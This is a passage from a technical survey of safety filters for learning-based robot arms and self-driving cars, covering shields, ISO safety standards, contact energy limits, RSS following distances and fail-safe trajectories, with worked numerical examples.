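The xArm7 policy had learned its task without the obstacle and succeeded in 64% of runs under those conditions. With the obstacle present, X-Safe prevented collisions, but the success rate stayed below 64%. In the remaining failures, the policy repeatedly pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it away. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the policy with the filter, which would let it learn a way round the obstacle.

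The collision check also depends on where the cameras place each object. In another 20 runs, Beaudin and colleagues used an estimated obstacle position and enlarged the obstacle by 2 mm, their calculated calibration error. The arm again had no collisions. A robot allowed less risk needs a larger margin. If the position error towards the arm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a 2 mm margin is too small 2.3% of the time. Reducing that probability to 0.00000028, the per-step risk from the hourly example, takes a margin of about 5 mm.

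Even that calculation assumes that the error changes at every step. A badly calibrated camera is wrong by the same amount all day, so the 2.3% may mean that one robot in 44 is always at risk from this error and the others never are. Similarly, the guarantee of Vignola and colleagues holds for all episodes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.01, up to 20 robots in a fleet of 1,000 could have a faulty model, and the guarantee would not cover any of their episodes.

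Checking a stated probability requires enough tests. If the true collision rate were 11% per run, 25 runs would still pass without a collision about 5% of the time, so the xArm7 result cannot rule out a rate that high. Supporting a limit of 1% per hour with 95% confidence requires 299 independent hours without a violation. The test conditions must also resemble those of the robot's actual work, so a wetter floor, a different camera or a retrained policy may require new tests.

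## Robots that share a workspace with people

People react to a robot but also move for reasons of their own, so the robot's action only partly determines what happens next. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) treats the person as an *exogenous* input to the Markov decision process, a part of the state that changes independently of the robot's actions. This keeps the model simple but leaves out the person's response to the robot. Someone may step back from a fast arm but not from a slow one, so recordings made beside one robot may not describe how people behave beside another.

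A robot in a factory also cannot learn which actions are dangerous by hitting people, so its set of allowed actions has to be right before it first moves. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated robot arm beside a recorded human figure. Without a safety filter, the arm hit the figure in about 20% of the 6,000 episodes in a training run, or some 1,200 times.

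### Two approaches in the ISO standard

ISO 10218 is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition of its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers complete installations and replaced a 2011 edition. It includes two ways for people and moving robots to share a space. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Under *power and force limiting*, the moving robot may touch a person, but the force, pressure or energy of the contact must stay below a limit for the part of the body touched.

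Any contact with a moving robot counts as a failure under separation monitoring, but only contact above the force limit does under force limiting, so more states are safe with force limiting and more actions are safe in each of them.

The 2025 edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work with people. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can cause serious injury with a blade. A mandatory annex contains the rules for calculating the separation distance, and another annex gives the contact limits as guidance.

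The standard applies only to workplaces with adult workers and no public access. It excludes medical and household robots, and it does not cover the hazards of a mobile platform driving around with an arm mounted on it. A designer therefore cannot rely on it alone for a hospital robot or for an arm that travels through a warehouse.

### From a distance to a set of speeds

Speed and separation monitoring turns the distance to a person into a set of feasible speeds. The following figures are illustrative, and a real installation needs measured values. A person can approach at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3v seconds to brake from speed v. The designer adds a margin of 0.1 m for measurement errors. The distance needed at speed v is

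D(v) = 1.6(0.1 + 0.3v) + 0.1v + 0.15v² + 0.1

The first term is how far the person can walk before the robot stops. The second is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake. The third is the robot's braking distance, which is its average speed while braking, v/2, times its braking time, 0.3v, or 0.15v².

| Robot speed (m/s) | Person covers (m) | Robot covers (m) | Distance needed, with margin (m) |
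|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 2.02 |

The constraint signal is D(v) − d, where d is the current distance, and its threshold is 0. Solving for v gives the highest feasible speed:

v_max = ( √(0.1804 + 0.6d) − 0.58 ) / 0.3

When the person is 1.5 m away, the robot may move at up to 1.53 m/s, and at 0.5 m the limit is 0.38 m/s. Below 0.26 m the only feasible speed is zero, because even a very slow robot needs 0.1 s to react, during which the person can cover 0.16 m.

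At low robot speeds, most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the assumed walking speed and the reaction time matter more than the brakes. At a robot speed of 1 m/s, doubling the reaction time to 0.2 s increases the distance from 0.99 m to 1.25 m. Raising the person's speed to 2 m/s instead increases it to 1.15 m. Thumm and Althoff assume 2 m/s, while Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume 1.6 m/s, although both cite the same standard on approach speeds.

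The formula ensures only that the robot is stationary when the person arrives. As with the stationary cart in the earlier example, a stopped robot counts as safe by convention, even if someone then walks into it. But walking at 1.6 m/s into a stationary steel arm can hurt, and a hot or sharp tool on the arm can injure someone. The designer has to deal with those hazards separately, for example by putting a guard over the tool.

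### A shield that always keeps a way to stop

The safety filter of Thumm and Althoff, which they call a *shield*, was an early way to apply separation monitoring to a learned controller. The learned policy chooses a new target position for the arm's joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it makes about 50 checks for each decision of the policy. Each check has four steps:

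1. The shield calculates the person's reachable set for the time that the robot needs to stop. It starts from the measured position, allows for measurement error and lets every joint of the body move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.
2. It plans the next short stretch of the *intended path* towards the policy's target.
3. It adds a *braking path*, which continues along the same route but slows the arm to a complete stop.
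4. It checks whether the arm could touch the person's reachable set anywhere on the two paths combined. If not, the arm follows the intended path. Otherwise, it follows the last braking path that passed.

To make the check fast, the shield encloses each part of the robot's arm and the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The distance between two capsules is easy to calculate, and a whole check takes about half a millisecond.

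The safety proof uses the induction argument for controlled invariant sets, with the braking path as the safe action. The arm starts at rest and moves only once a braking path has passed the check. That path stays valid until another passes, because the check covered everything the person could do until the arm stops.

Hard braking lets the arm keep moving when people are closer. The intended path limits each joint to an acceleration of 2 rad/s², which is gentle on the machine, but the braking path allows 10 rad/s². From the top joint speed of 2 rad/s, a hard stop takes about 0.23 s and a gentle one about 1.1 s, including the time for the braking to build up. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s can cover about 0.45 m during the hard stop but more than 2 m during the gentle one, so with gentle braking the arm would have to stop for almost anyone in the room.

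In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions while the recorded figure walked up to the table and used a wrench. The shield prevented every collision with the moving arm. By the end of training, the arm reached the target in about 65% of episodes with or without the shield. In another 10% or so of the shielded arm's episodes, the figure walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. The guarantee does not cover this kind of contact, though the 10% may be too high because a real person would often notice the arm and stop.

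In the second experiment, the figure stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded arm collided in nearly every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. It never learned to reach the target reliably, because each collision ended the episode before the arm could find a way round. The shielded arm learned to go round the figure. These results come only from simulation, with one recorded movement that the researchers shifted in time and position.

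### Allowing contact below an energy limit

Separation monitoring often stops the robot when people work close to it. Thumm and colleagues therefore extended the method to power and force limiting in a system called *SARA shield*. The system still checks an intended path followed by a braking path, but it lets the robot touch a person if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough.

The limit depends on whether the robot could trap the person. In a *constrained contact*, the robot presses a body part against something, such as a table or another part of the robot. In an *unconstrained contact*, the body part can move away. The system accepts a path if one of these conditions holds for every part of the robot, every part of the body and every moment on the path:

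- No contact is possible.
- A contact is possible, the robot cannot trap the body part, and the energy is below the limit for unconstrained contact.
- The robot might trap the body part, but the energy is below the lower limit for constrained contact.

The system can rule out trapping if a person's hand cannot reach the table in time, if the gap between robot and table is wider than the hand, or if every point on that part of the robot is moving away from the table. Two hands that might touch need a wider gap, so the system adds their thicknesses. If each hand is 4 cm thick, a 6 cm gap is wide enough for one but could trap both.

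The next table gives the energy limits for a hand. The speeds are illustrative and follow from v = √(2E/m), where m = 4.26 kg is the *reflected mass* (the mass a person would feel at the point of contact) in one of the experiments.

| Shape of the robot part | Limit if the hand may be trapped | Speed | Limit if the hand is free | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
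| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |

A gripper with an exposed edge may therefore move about four times as fast near a free hand as near one it could trap against a tabletop. The tabulated limits also show why a single low speed is not always safe. A draft of the ISO standard treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as acceptable for blunt robots. At that speed, a mass of 4.26 kg carries 0.13 J, more than six times the limit for an edge and a trapped hand.

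The energy limit for a free hand is higher for a wedge than for a blunt surface because the two limits rest on different kinds of evidence. The blunt limits come from the draft ISO standard and largely reflect the onset of pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from tests of skin damage on animal tissue. A 2 J blow from a wedge might therefore leave the skin intact and still hurt.

To compare safety methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary robot arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have travelled along its path under each method, as a share of the distance it would have covered without safety limits.

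| Method | Path completed with a blunt tool | Proven safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as constrained | 82.3% | Yes |
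| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Most of the improvement over Thumm and Althoff's method, which stops the robot at the last moment, comes from allowing gentle contact. Distinguishing the types of contact added another 10 percentage points. The people in the recordings had no moving robot to react to, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a real arm working beside a person. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, and the stopping method completed 55.9%. People's reactions to the robot therefore seem to have made little difference in these tasks.

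The researchers also measured impacts by driving the arm into a device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested four tool shapes on five body parts, with five impacts per combination, and none of the 100 impacts exceeded the force limit. To test unconstrained contacts, they had the arm hit a pendulum 145 times, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the limit allowed. A pendulum measures only the energy that the robot passes on, so the heavier pendulums are the harder test. In a perfectly elastic collision, the arm would pass on nearly all its energy to a 4.1 kg pendulum but only about two-thirds to the lightest, which weighed 1.1 kg.

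In the tests with the force device, the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the impacts support the energy calculation but do not test whether the cameras would find a real hand in time. The proof assumes that the person does not add to the impact by moving into the robot. If a hand moves at 1.6 m/s towards an edge that approaches at 0.42 m/s, the closing speed is almost five times the robot's own speed, and the corresponding energy is about 23 times as high.

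Some tasks require contact, such as picking small objects out of a person's open palm. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to do this and included the contact force in the reward. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N of contact force, their limit for discomfort, in 52% of runs. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut this to 13%. Further terms for smooth movement and a slower final approach reduced it to 0.2%, and the policy succeeded in about 87% of runs. Two standard algorithms with cost limits succeeded in 33% and 56% of runs.

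On the real robot, they added a filter that capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 J. They put the moving mass at 0.93 kg, so the cap allows speeds up to 0.80 m/s. In 360 handovers with twelve participants, the measured force stayed below 10 N. If the handovers were independent, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that the force exceeds 10 N in at most 0.8% of handovers. But each participant did many handovers, so the evidence about people in general is weaker.

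The energy cap is also less strict than it seems. Under the formula that Thumm and colleagues take from the draft standard, the peak force is √(2KE), where K is the stiffness of the body part and E is the energy. An energy of 0.30 J keeps the force below 50 N only if K is less than about 4,200 N/m. A stiffer hand, or one pressed against a table, needs a lower cap. The forces in the handovers were probably low more because the policy learned to approach gently than because of the filter.

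### Choosing tasks that keep out of the way

A robot can also avoid slowing down by working away from where people are about to go. Faroni and colleagues tested this with an arm that put small items into any of four boxes while a person packed, inspected and refilled them. The existing safety system slowed the arm in steps as the person came closer. They trained a neural network on data from about 90 minutes of operation to predict the arm's average speed over the next 14 seconds for each choice of box.

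| How the robot chose a box | Time per task | Average share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 55% |
| At random | 24.7 s | 60% |
| Furthest from the person now | 24.5 s | 60% |
| Highest predicted speed | 18.6 s | 74% |

Choosing the box furthest from the person hardly helped, because the person had often moved by the time the arm arrived. Using predictions cut the time per task by a quarter compared with random choice. Each method ran for only about 25 minutes, but a second version of the task, with 180 choices per method, gave a similar result (20.2 s against 24.9 s).

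The network has no control over the safety limits, so a bad prediction makes the robot slower but not more dangerous. In a simulation, networks trained on the wrong safety settings raised the time per task from 17.7 s to between 18.7 and 19.3 s, which was shorter than the 20.1 s for random choice. The method depends on people repeating the same kinds of movement. In the real test, the person pressed a button at the start of each new operation to tell the robot what came next.

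Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, trained a similar planner for a robot and a person who clear blocks from the same table. The robot earns reward for finished blocks and loses some whenever it replans its path around the person's arms. Over 20 runs per strategy, it chose fewer blocks that the person was obstructing and replanned less often than robots that picked blocks at random, in a fixed order or by current availability. Its path check uses only the arms' current position, not everywhere they could reach, so a person who moves quickly could get in the way after the check. The robot would still need a shield like Thumm and Althoff's.

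### When stopping is not safe

All these shields rely on stopping as the fallback action. In three situations, stopping can itself cause harm.

Stopping a robot that has trapped a hand against a table keeps it from pressing harder but does not release the hand. SARA shield limits only the first peak of force, which occurs within roughly the first half-second. Thumm and colleagues needed a separate force sensor and a reaction within 100 milliseconds to limit the pressure that follows. To release the hand, the robot has to move back or go limp, and either movement needs its own safety check because a second person may be standing behind the arm. The ISO standard also covers moving a robot without drive power, which matters if someone has to free a colleague after a power cut.

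A carried load can make a hard stop dangerous too. Suppose a gripper holds a 5 kg box by friction and can resist a total force of 50 N. The box's weight takes up 49 N. Horizontal braking adds a force at right angles to the weight, and the total reaches 50 N at a braking rate of only about 2 m/s². The braking time in the separation example, 0.3v, corresponds to 3.3 m/s², so the robot would drop the box. Braking at 2 m/s² raises the braking time to 0.5v and the distance needed at 1 m/s from 0.99 m to 1.41 m. The feasible speeds therefore depend on the load, so the state has to include it. The SAGE experiments showed a similar problem, where a filter that prevented collisions made the robots drop their load more often.

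Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, may be the most dangerous choice for a humanoid. An industrial arm has brakes that hold it still without power, but a robot on two legs needs its motors to stay upright. A 35 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor releases about 240 J if it falls. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 1.6 J for a blunt impact on the chest. The fall can seriously injure a person even if only a small part of the energy reaches them.

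A new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), will address this. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including those on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces without public access. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version on which national members comment, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a robot to it. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

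Work on the first part began in May 2025. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they plan to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin of the US Association for Advancing Automation told a conference that the experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. They therefore defined the category by the risk of falling, regardless of how many arms or legs a robot has.

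Until then, designers need a different fallback. A humanoid can stand still with its motors on, or kneel or sit down before switching them off. Standing works only while the power and the balance controller work. Kneeling takes time, so the robot needs enough stored energy to finish the movement after a power failure. If neither option is certain to work, people have to stay out of the area where the robot could land. A robot 1.3 m tall can fall 1.3 m in any direction. If the fall takes a second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can enter that area from 2.9 m away from the robot. The arm in the earlier example needs only 0.99 m at 1 m/s.

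### The freezing robot problem

Worst-case predictions can leave a robot with no safe action except staying where it is for as long as people are nearby. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. In Thumm and Althoff's first experiment, about 25% of the shielded arm's episodes ran out of time, mostly because the figure was blocking the way to the target. Under the method that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base, the arm completed only 6.8% of its path.

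The problem is worst if the robot plans its whole route in advance. After two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 3.2 m, so the reachable set fills an ordinary corridor and every route crosses it. The shields avoid much of this by looking ahead only until the robot can stop. In the separation example, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.4 s to stop, and a person can walk 0.64 m in that time.

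A short lookahead does not help in a crowd, however. Suppose a cart 0.6 m wide drives down a corridor 2 m wide and follows the separation formula. If one person, 0.5 m wide, walks towards it along the opposite wall, the gap between them is 0.9 m and the cart can pass at about 0.9 m/s. If people walk along both walls and the cart is in the middle, each gap is only 0.2 m. This is less than the minimum of 0.26 m, so the cart has to stop and cannot start again while people keep coming.

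One reply is that people do not behave like the worst case. They make room for each other, and a robot could count on them to make room for it. If the cart's planner predicts that people will step aside, it can choose a route through a gap that does not exist yet. The cart's movement also helps create the gap by showing people where it is heading, a signal they don't get if the cart waits for the gap to open first.

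Expecting people to step aside describes how crowds move well, but is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Suppose 95% of people step aside and the cart meets 200 people a day. Ten of them will not, perhaps because they are carrying a box or looking at a phone. If the cart still has a filter that assumes the worst case, each of these encounters delays it by a few seconds, but if the expectation of cooperation replaces the filter, each could end in a collision. The share who step aside may also fall once people learn that the cart always stops.

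The expectation that people will cooperate therefore belongs in the policy, not in the test for safe actions. Faroni and colleagues separate the two in this way, using predictions about people only to decide which box the robot chooses. Even with this separation, the cart stays stuck between two lines of people because the filter allows no movement there.

With power and force limiting, a robot can keep moving slowly towards people if contact at low speed is harmless. Its motion shows them where it is going, and a person who does not step aside receives only a light push. SARA shield already relies on some cooperation, since it assumes that people do not move into the robot hard enough to hurt themselves. The method helps heavy robots less because they must move more slowly. With a limit of 0.49 J for a hand, the arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg can move at 0.48 m/s, but a 100 kg cart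 can move at only 0.10 m/s. The cart must also be unable to trap anyone against a wall, which is hard to ensure in a narrow corridor. A heavy cart may therefore need a wider aisle, or a delivery time when fewer people are about.

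## Self-driving vehicles in traffic

Unlike a heavy cart that can wait for an empty aisle, a car has to drive among other vehicles. On a two-way country road, an oncoming car may pass only 2 m to the side. If its driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it covers that distance in one second. Two cars that each drive at 25 m/s get 50 m closer in that second, so the other car cannot avoid a collision if the swerve comes at the wrong moment. Another driver can also hit a parked car. If every collision counts as a failure and other drivers may do anything physically possible, hardly any state on a public road lies in the viability kernel.

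### Legal safety and passive safety

Designers therefore often require only legal or passive safety, as Krasowski and colleagues note. Under this weaker requirement, a crash that someone else makes unavoidable does not count against the vehicle.

- **Legal safety** means that the vehicle never causes a collision while other road users obey a stated list of rules.
- **Passive safety** means that if a collision does happen, the vehicle is at rest.

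Legal safety and passive safety change different parts of the model. Legal safety counts every collision as a failure but excludes next states that other people could cause only by breaking traffic rules. An action is legally safe if every remaining next state also has a legally safe action. Passive safety places no limits on what other people do but, as with the stationary cart, counts a collision as a failure only if the self-driving vehicle is moving.

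Passive safety suits slow robots better than cars. On the country road, the oncoming car can arrive within a second of starting to swerve. To stop within that second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² could drive at no more than 8 m/s (29 km/h), even if it reacted instantly. Passive safety also doesn't depend on where the vehicle stops, so a car that has stopped on a railway crossing when a train arrives still meets the definition.

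These definitions formally meet the requirement that every state keep a safe action, but they weaken what "safe" means. By the usual induction argument, a car that starts in a legally safe state and takes only legally safe actions never causes a crash in the model. It may still hit a pedestrian who steps out against a red light and count as legally safe, because the pedestrian broke a rule. Without the weaker meaning, the kernel would be empty and give a designer no guidance.

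The definition is reasonable as a minimum, provided the designer states the rules and measures how often people break them. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a violation and a car has 1,000 encounters a day, its guarantee does not hold about once every ten days. The car then needs a second objective, such as braking as early as possible or reducing the speed of the impact. Without one, it could fail to avoid a crash it can foresee if the other driver would be at fault.

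### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, turns legal safety into formulas. Its best-known rule sets the distance to the car ahead. The follower drives at speed v and the leader at v_L. The worst case has three parts:

1. The leader brakes as hard as it can, at b_L, and travels v_L²/(2b_L) before it stops.
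2. The follower needs a response time ρ. During this time it may still be accelerating at a, so it travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
3. The follower then brakes at b or harder and travels at most (v + aρ)²/(2b).

The follower's total distance minus the leader's gives the smallest safe gap, or zero if the result is negative:

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the response time is 1 s, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². If the follower brakes at 4 m/s², the gap must be 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m. If it also brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap falls to 31 + 64 − 56.25 = 38.75 m. At 30 m/s, the cars cover these distances in 3.4 and 1.3 seconds.

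The same formula gives a feasible action set. A car that chooses its acceleration once a second knows what it will do in the next second, so it can put the planned a into the formula instead of the worst case of 2. The constraint signal is the resulting distance minus the actual gap, with a threshold of 0. At 30 m/s, the highest feasible accelerations are:

| Gap (m) | Own braking of 4 m/s² | Own braking of 8 m/s² |
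|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 60 | −3.47 | 2 |
| 40 | None | 2 |
| 20 | None | −2.45 |

At a gap of 60 m, the car must brake almost as hard as it can under the first assumption, but may speed up under the second. At 40 m, the car has no feasible action under the first assumption. RSS still requires it to brake until it has restored the safe distance. If another driver created the short gap by cutting in, RSS assigns the blame to that driver.

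Assuming stronger brakes makes the car more useful but makes its safety depend more on the road surface. Suppose the designer assumes braking of 8 m/s², the car follows at 38.75 m, and a wet patch under its own tyres allows only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the car ahead with a speed difference of about 19 m/s (69 km/h). The safe distance also depends on how the leader is assumed to stop. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, its braking distance drops out of the formula, and even the cautious follower would need 159 m instead of 102.75 m.

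Comparing stopping distances can underestimate the safe gap when the follower has better brakes than the leader. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the leader drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², and both start braking at the same time. Their stopping distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, a difference of 6.25 m. But the follower is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 12.5 m in that time, so with a gap of only 6.25 m the cars would collide before either stopped. Pek and Althoff use a second formula for this case in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

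They also criticise RSS because it relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, which real drivers may not do, and because it lacks a formal specification that a car could check while driving. The second objection is stronger, because their own method also relies on other people obeying traffic law, though it can adjust its predictions for an individual who has already broken a rule.

### Fail-safe trajectories

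Pek and Althoff's method checks each plan just before the car carries it out, a process called *online verification*. It works with any planner, including a neural network, because it checks the plan and not the program that made it. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The planner proposes an *intended trajectory*, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction program computes everywhere that each of them could legally be at each later moment.
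3. The verifier finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which it can still guarantee an escape. The time until that point is the *time-to-react*.
4. From there it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which avoids all the predicted positions and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.

If all four steps succeed, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react. If a later cycle fails, the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory it already has. The proof is the same induction as for Thumm and Althoff's robot arm.

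The verifier accepts an end state if the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead either to brake or to swerve into the next lane. Swerving 3.5 m with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² takes √(2 × 3.5/8) = 0.94 s, plus 0.3 s for the steering to react. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the car covers about 17 m in that time. Braking at 4 m/s² with the same reaction time takes about 28 m. A car with a free lane beside it can therefore wait longer before it intervenes.

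Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the BMW weave from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it directly in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated. The hardest swerve reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s². These tests show that a real car can follow the planned escapes. They provide less evidence about perception, since the computer supplied the dangerous movements.

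The researchers recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route into Munich in March 2019, then ran the verifier on the data to find out how often the method would intervene. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of the verifier's 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. The researchers then examined each failure by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Cause | Checks | Justified? |
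|---|---|---|
| The human driver followed too closely | 26 | Yes |
| Sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian stepped onto the road | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction left out right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The optimisation program failed | 14 | No |
| A car ahead turned into a parking area outside the map | 7 | No |

The most common false alarm occurred because the prediction left out a traffic rule. When the BMW began to turn right, for example, the prediction allowed an oncoming car to turn left across its path, although that car had to give way. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. The verifier ran more than four times a second, so one traffic situation can produce several failed checks, and the count of 101 overstates how often a passenger would have noticed anything.

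When the car stays in its lane, the method deliberately excludes the vehicle behind from verification, because that vehicle's driver is legally required to keep a safe distance. An unnecessary emergency stop can therefore be legally safe and still cause a rear-end collision, so reducing false alarms improves safety as well as comfort.

### Lane changes with predicted sets

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) builds an action mask from a prediction of everywhere the other vehicles could be. The learned policy can change to the left lane, change to the right lane or continue. For each action, a planner generates possible paths over at most 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The planner adds this braking only to check that the car could still stop at the end of the path, and the car never carries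 it out. If no path for an action avoids everywhere the other vehicles could be, the mask removes that action. When the mask removes every action, a separately verified cruise control takes over and follows the car ahead at a safe distance.

The researchers trained and tested the policy on HighD, the motorway recordings that Kalweit and colleagues also used for their lane-changing car. They deleted one vehicle from each recording and had the policy drive from that vehicle's first position to its last, which took about 12 seconds. They tried a plain network and one with memory.

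| Policy | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No mask, plain | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Mask, with memory | 0% | 87.5% |
| Mask, plain | 0% | 75.4% |

The count of zero collisions depends on the legal definition of safety. The other vehicles followed recorded paths and could not react to the learned car, and some drove into the back of it. The researchers excluded these scenarios because the learned car had not caused the collision.

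The safe distance here assumes a reaction time of 0.32 s and that both cars brake at 11.5 m/s², which is harder than most tyres can manage even on a dry road. At 30 m/s, this gives a gap of 9.6 m, compared with 38.75 m and 102.75 m in the RSS example. Each gap is correct under its own assumptions, so a claim of zero collisions means little unless the reader knows the assumed braking and reaction time.

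When the mask was removed after training, the policies that had trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, because they had never experienced the situations it prevented. When the mask was added to the policies that had trained without it, they reached the goal in 87% of scenarios with no collisions, as often as the better policy that had trained with it. When Kalweit and colleagues added the mask only after training, however, their car never changed lane. The human drivers in HighD changed lane in only about one recording in ten, so most of the HighD tasks needed little planning that a mask could disrupt.

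Training with the mask took 16 times as much computing time. The policy needed a third as many training steps, but each step took 49 times as long because the mask checks every possible path instead of only the chosen one. The masked car was also more cautious than human drivers in dense traffic, where the predicted positions leave little free space. In later work, Wang and Althoff combined a learned policy with fail-safe trajectories. The policy's action generates the intended trajectory, and a safety layer checks it.

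### Highway driving and policy repair since 2025

Some recent work still uses expected-cost budgets. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025) explains that such methods often fail to reach zero violations because, as the policy improves, violations become too rare for the policy to learn much from them. The paper's method predicts how surrounding vehicles will interact and adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost, so the policy receives a risk signal before a violation occurs. But the method limits the average of this risk, so it does not give each state a set of safe actions.

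In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a system with up to 11 neural networks for keeping and changing lanes. It uses a safe distance and the distances to nearby vehicles to determine which networks are active. This is designed to avoid the sudden jerks that can occur when a car switches between a learned policy and a conventional controller. They report that the system was much safer and more efficient than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic.

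The simulator supplies the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, so the tests do not cover sensor errors. A more serious concern is how the system handles vehicles it cannot see. If the car detects nobody ahead, the system assumes a vehicle at the edge of its range that is driving at top speed. If it detects nobody behind, it assumes a stationary one. Both assumptions are close to the best case. If the range is 100 m and a broken-down car stands just beyond it, a car approaching at 30 m/s, with a 1 s response and braking of 4 m/s², needs 142.5 m to stop and cannot do so in time. A cautious design would assume a stationary vehicle ahead and a fast one behind.

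Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, start from a driving policy that already works most of the time and change it only where it would crash. They divide the states into groups:

- The *feasible set* of the policy contains the states from which it stays safe forever without help. It is smaller than the viability kernel, which includes states that only a better policy could keep safe.
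- The *recoverable set* contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions leads safely back to it.
- From the remaining states, the car cannot safely return to the feasible set.

The feasible set comes from a deletion algorithm like the one for the braking vehicle, except that each state has only one action, the one the policy would choose. For the recoverable set, they compute a score G. It is 1 in the feasible set and 0 after a failure. Elsewhere it is

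G(s) = β × max over a of G(s′)

Here β is a number below 1. If the quickest safe way back takes n steps, G is βⁿ, so actions with a high G return the car quickly. A second network learns corrections that raise G. A gate adds them to the original policy's output only in the recoverable set, so the output is unchanged in the feasible set.

In practice, neural networks estimate both sets. The gate opens when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when feasibility rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents the gate from rapidly opening and closing. The threshold on G limits how long a recovery may take. With β = 0.95, for instance, the limit is 44 steps.

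One test shows that the right correction is sometimes to speed up rather than brake. The car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle moved into its path from the side. The original policy braked harder and collided. The edited policy sped up in three short bursts, from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and passed with 0.53 m to spare. Without either of the first two bursts, it crashed. But speeding up towards a red light may conflict with another rule, so a designer would have to explicitly give collision avoidance priority.

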